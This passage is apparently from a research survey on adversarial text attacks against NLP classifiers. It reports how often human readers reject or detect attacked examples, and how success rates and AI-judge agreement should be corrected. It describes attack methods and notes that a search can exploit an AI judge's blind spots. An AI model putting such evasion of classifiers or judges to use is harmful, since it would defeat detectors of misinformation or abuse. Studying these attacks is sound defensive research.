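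A program first discarded every example that failed to fool all three of the models used to make the test set, then those that changed more than 15% of the words. Five trained crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The last column below gives the share of the labelled examples that people rejected.

| Task | Removed by program | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, of those people saw |
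|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE (entailment) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 68% |

Even these shares may not apply to everything the attacks produced. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one, all three models are likely to change their answers, so the first filter may have kept too many examples with invalid labels. The 15% limit probably had the opposite effect.

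Rejection rates also varied widely between attacks. On SST-2, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which in this study introduced typing errors such as "bybble" for "bubble". Readers can usually work out a misspelt word, so the correct label stays the same even though the change is easy to see.

The finished test set still gives some evidence about defences. RoBERTa averaged 50.2 out of 100 on it without adversarial training and 50.5 with FreeLB, an adversarial training method. Both versions scored above 91 on ordinary GLUE. But the set also includes distracting additions and human-written examples, so these scores do not isolate the effect of word swaps.

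### Synonyms with the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee also used a dictionary to check the replacement words. They took 4,140 successful examples from PWWS, which finds synonyms in WordNet, a database that lists each word's senses separately. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to praise, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. WordNet lists "urge" under the other sense, to push for something, but PWWS does not distinguish between the senses.

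PWWS replaced 26,600 words, 20.2% of them with a synonym that had the right sense and 75.4% with one that had the wrong sense. It replaced most of the rest with another form of the same word. Other methods did worse. When Chiang and Lee asked for 30 candidates per word, the embedding method that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, and BERT supplied 0.08 or 0.14, depending on how they used it. More than 27 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the original word.

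These figures concern individual words, so they don't show whether a text's label has changed. A news item about football can contain several wrong synonyms and still plainly be about sport. An automatic tool also assigned a sense to each original word, and its errors would make some good synonyms look wrong.

### What 378 readers noticed

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), makes label validity and suspicion easier to separate. They ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for three sets of reviews and recruited 378 people, about half of them through Prolific. Each person read five attacked and five original texts of at most 50 words, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text as positive or negative and judged whether a computer had altered it.

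| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers could barely recover the original sentiment from BAE's and CLARE's texts, since guessing between the two labels would give 50%. Like BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE substitute words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits most of the places where "wonderful" does. The last four attacks in the table preserved the label almost as well as no attack, but readers still suspected about half or more of their texts.

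Morris and colleagues had found similar rates in a smaller test, where workers marked 57.0% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the originals as altered. The workers' overall accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8% under their stricter thresholds, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Unclear meaning was closely linked to suspicion. Readers suspected 86.8% of the attacked texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. In the texts they suspected, they found 45% of the altered words. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with up to 40% of their words changed, spread evenly across different amounts of change. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, so the overall suspicion rate could differ for the mix of texts that these attacks normally produce.

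One of their findings may come from a coding error. They report that readers saw more grammatical errors in texts they took to be human writing than in texts they suspected. But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as an error, then readers actually suspected 73.0% of the texts with bad grammar and 44.6% of those with good grammar, as one would expect. The results for individual attacks support this explanation, because the attacks with the highest reported error rates when readers saw a text alone had the lowest when readers compared it with its original (correlation of −0.91 across the nine attacks).

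LanguageTool again missed many of the errors that people noticed. It found errors in 17.7% of the attacked texts, while readers who saw the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

### Correcting the success rate

If an attack fools a classifier on 900 of 1,000 texts that it had labelled correctly, the reported success rate is 90%. If readers accept only 40% of those 900 as keeping their label, the attack has produced 360 valid examples, and the valid success rate is

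0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, or 36%

For a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean text, this correction raises accuracy under attack from 9.5% to 60.8%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a similar correction and calls the result the "real" attack success rate.

TextFooler's valid success rate depends heavily on how people judge its examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler had a 95.4% success rate on SST-2. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the original label to 85.9% of its texts, and multiplying the two figures gives a valid success rate of about 82%. If we instead use the 37% that passed the test of four agreeing votes out of five, the rate is about 35%. The two studies used different texts, and the one with the stricter test had already selected examples that fooled several models.

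Wang and colleagues also report their own corrected success rate, which is below 11% for every attack. This rate understates the success of an attacker with one target, because it counts an example as a failure if it fools that target but not the other two models.

A corrected rate is also a lower bound on what a careful attacker could achieve. TextFooler stops at the first text that fools the classifier. If a reader rejects that text, a longer search might find a valid one.

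Comparing attack success across classifiers requires correcting each classifier's rate for the share of successful examples that readers accept as valid. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an undefended classifier and 60% against a defended one, but has to change more words to fool the defended one. If readers accept 60% of the successful examples against the undefended classifier and 30% of those against the defended one, the valid success rate falls from 54% to 18%. The defence would then have reduced valid attacks by two thirds, while the reported success rate fell by only one third.

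### When readers matter, and when they disagree

As with images, some attackers do not need to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal PDFs. Their readers know that someone has altered the file and do not mind, as long as the content is intact. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise accept that human judgement may not matter when the targeted system involves no people. But even when the text does not need to look natural, its label usually matters, because an abusive message still has to be abusive to achieve its purpose.

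People also disagree about ordinary text, and an audit that ignores this blames the attack for their mistakes. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers gave the wrong label to 11.2% of original texts and 28.1% of attacked ones. Suppose they make mistakes at the same 11.2% rate whether or not an attack has reversed the sentiment. The share v of attacked texts that kept their label then satisfies

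0.719 = 0.888v + 0.112(1 − v)

which gives v = 0.78. On this estimate the attacks reversed about 22% of the labels, not 28%.

The same correction leaves most of the rejections in *Adversarial GLUE* unexplained. On clean text, individual workers were right 89.2% of the time for SST-2 and 80.4% for MNLI. If five such workers answered independently, requiring four correct votes would reject about 9% and 25% of clean examples. Workers rejected 53% and 71% of the attacked examples they saw. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 to 0.74 on clean text and 0.11 to 0.38 on attacked text.

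### Attacks written by language models

The audits mostly cover word swaps, and newer language models can rewrite a passage more fluently. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) compared its attack, TREPAT, with earlier methods on 350 examples from four tasks. Annotators preferred TREPAT's texts for preserving meaning in all four tasks and for natural language in every task except fact-checking. They agreed with one another 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Their preference for one attacked text over another does not show that either keeps its label.

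In *TF-Attack* (2024), which targets large language models, crowdworkers correctly labelled 93% of original IMDB reviews and 87% of attacked ones, a much smaller gap than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. However, the researchers removed widely differing ratings before averaging, which may have hidden some ambiguous texts. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), whose attack also uses a language model to write text, four people judged that the new texts preserved the meaning and looked natural. The attacks' creators ran all three tests, and no independent audit as large as Dyrmishi and colleagues' appears to cover this kind of attack.

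Newer word-level attacks can still score badly on meaning and fluency. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess five attacks on film reviews. GPT-4o correctly classified 91.5% of the original texts, but it scored the attacked texts at only 61% to 66% for preserved meaning and 28% to 38% for fluency.

### AI models as judges

Such scores are more trustworthy if AI judges agree with people. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave several language models the same instructions as three English teachers. They report that the stronger models' ratings matched the teachers' overall preferences for stories and adversarial sentences. Agreement on individual stories was weaker. The correlation between the teachers and one of OpenAI's models ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.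 The teachers also disagreed among themselves, which limits how well any model could match their ratings.

Recent models come closer to human agreement. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) asked two annotators and an AI judge whether attacked texts still meant the same as the originals. The study used 150 examples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

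κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a κ of 0.64 means that two judges agree 82% of the time. The AI judge's κ was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.63 between the two annotators. On this question it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

These results support using an AI judge to check finished examples, but they are less reassuring if the attack uses the judge to choose which texts to keep. The judge then has the same role as the similarity score that Morris fooled with antonyms, and the search may favour texts whose changed meaning the judge misses. Agreement on a random sample does not measure how often that happens.
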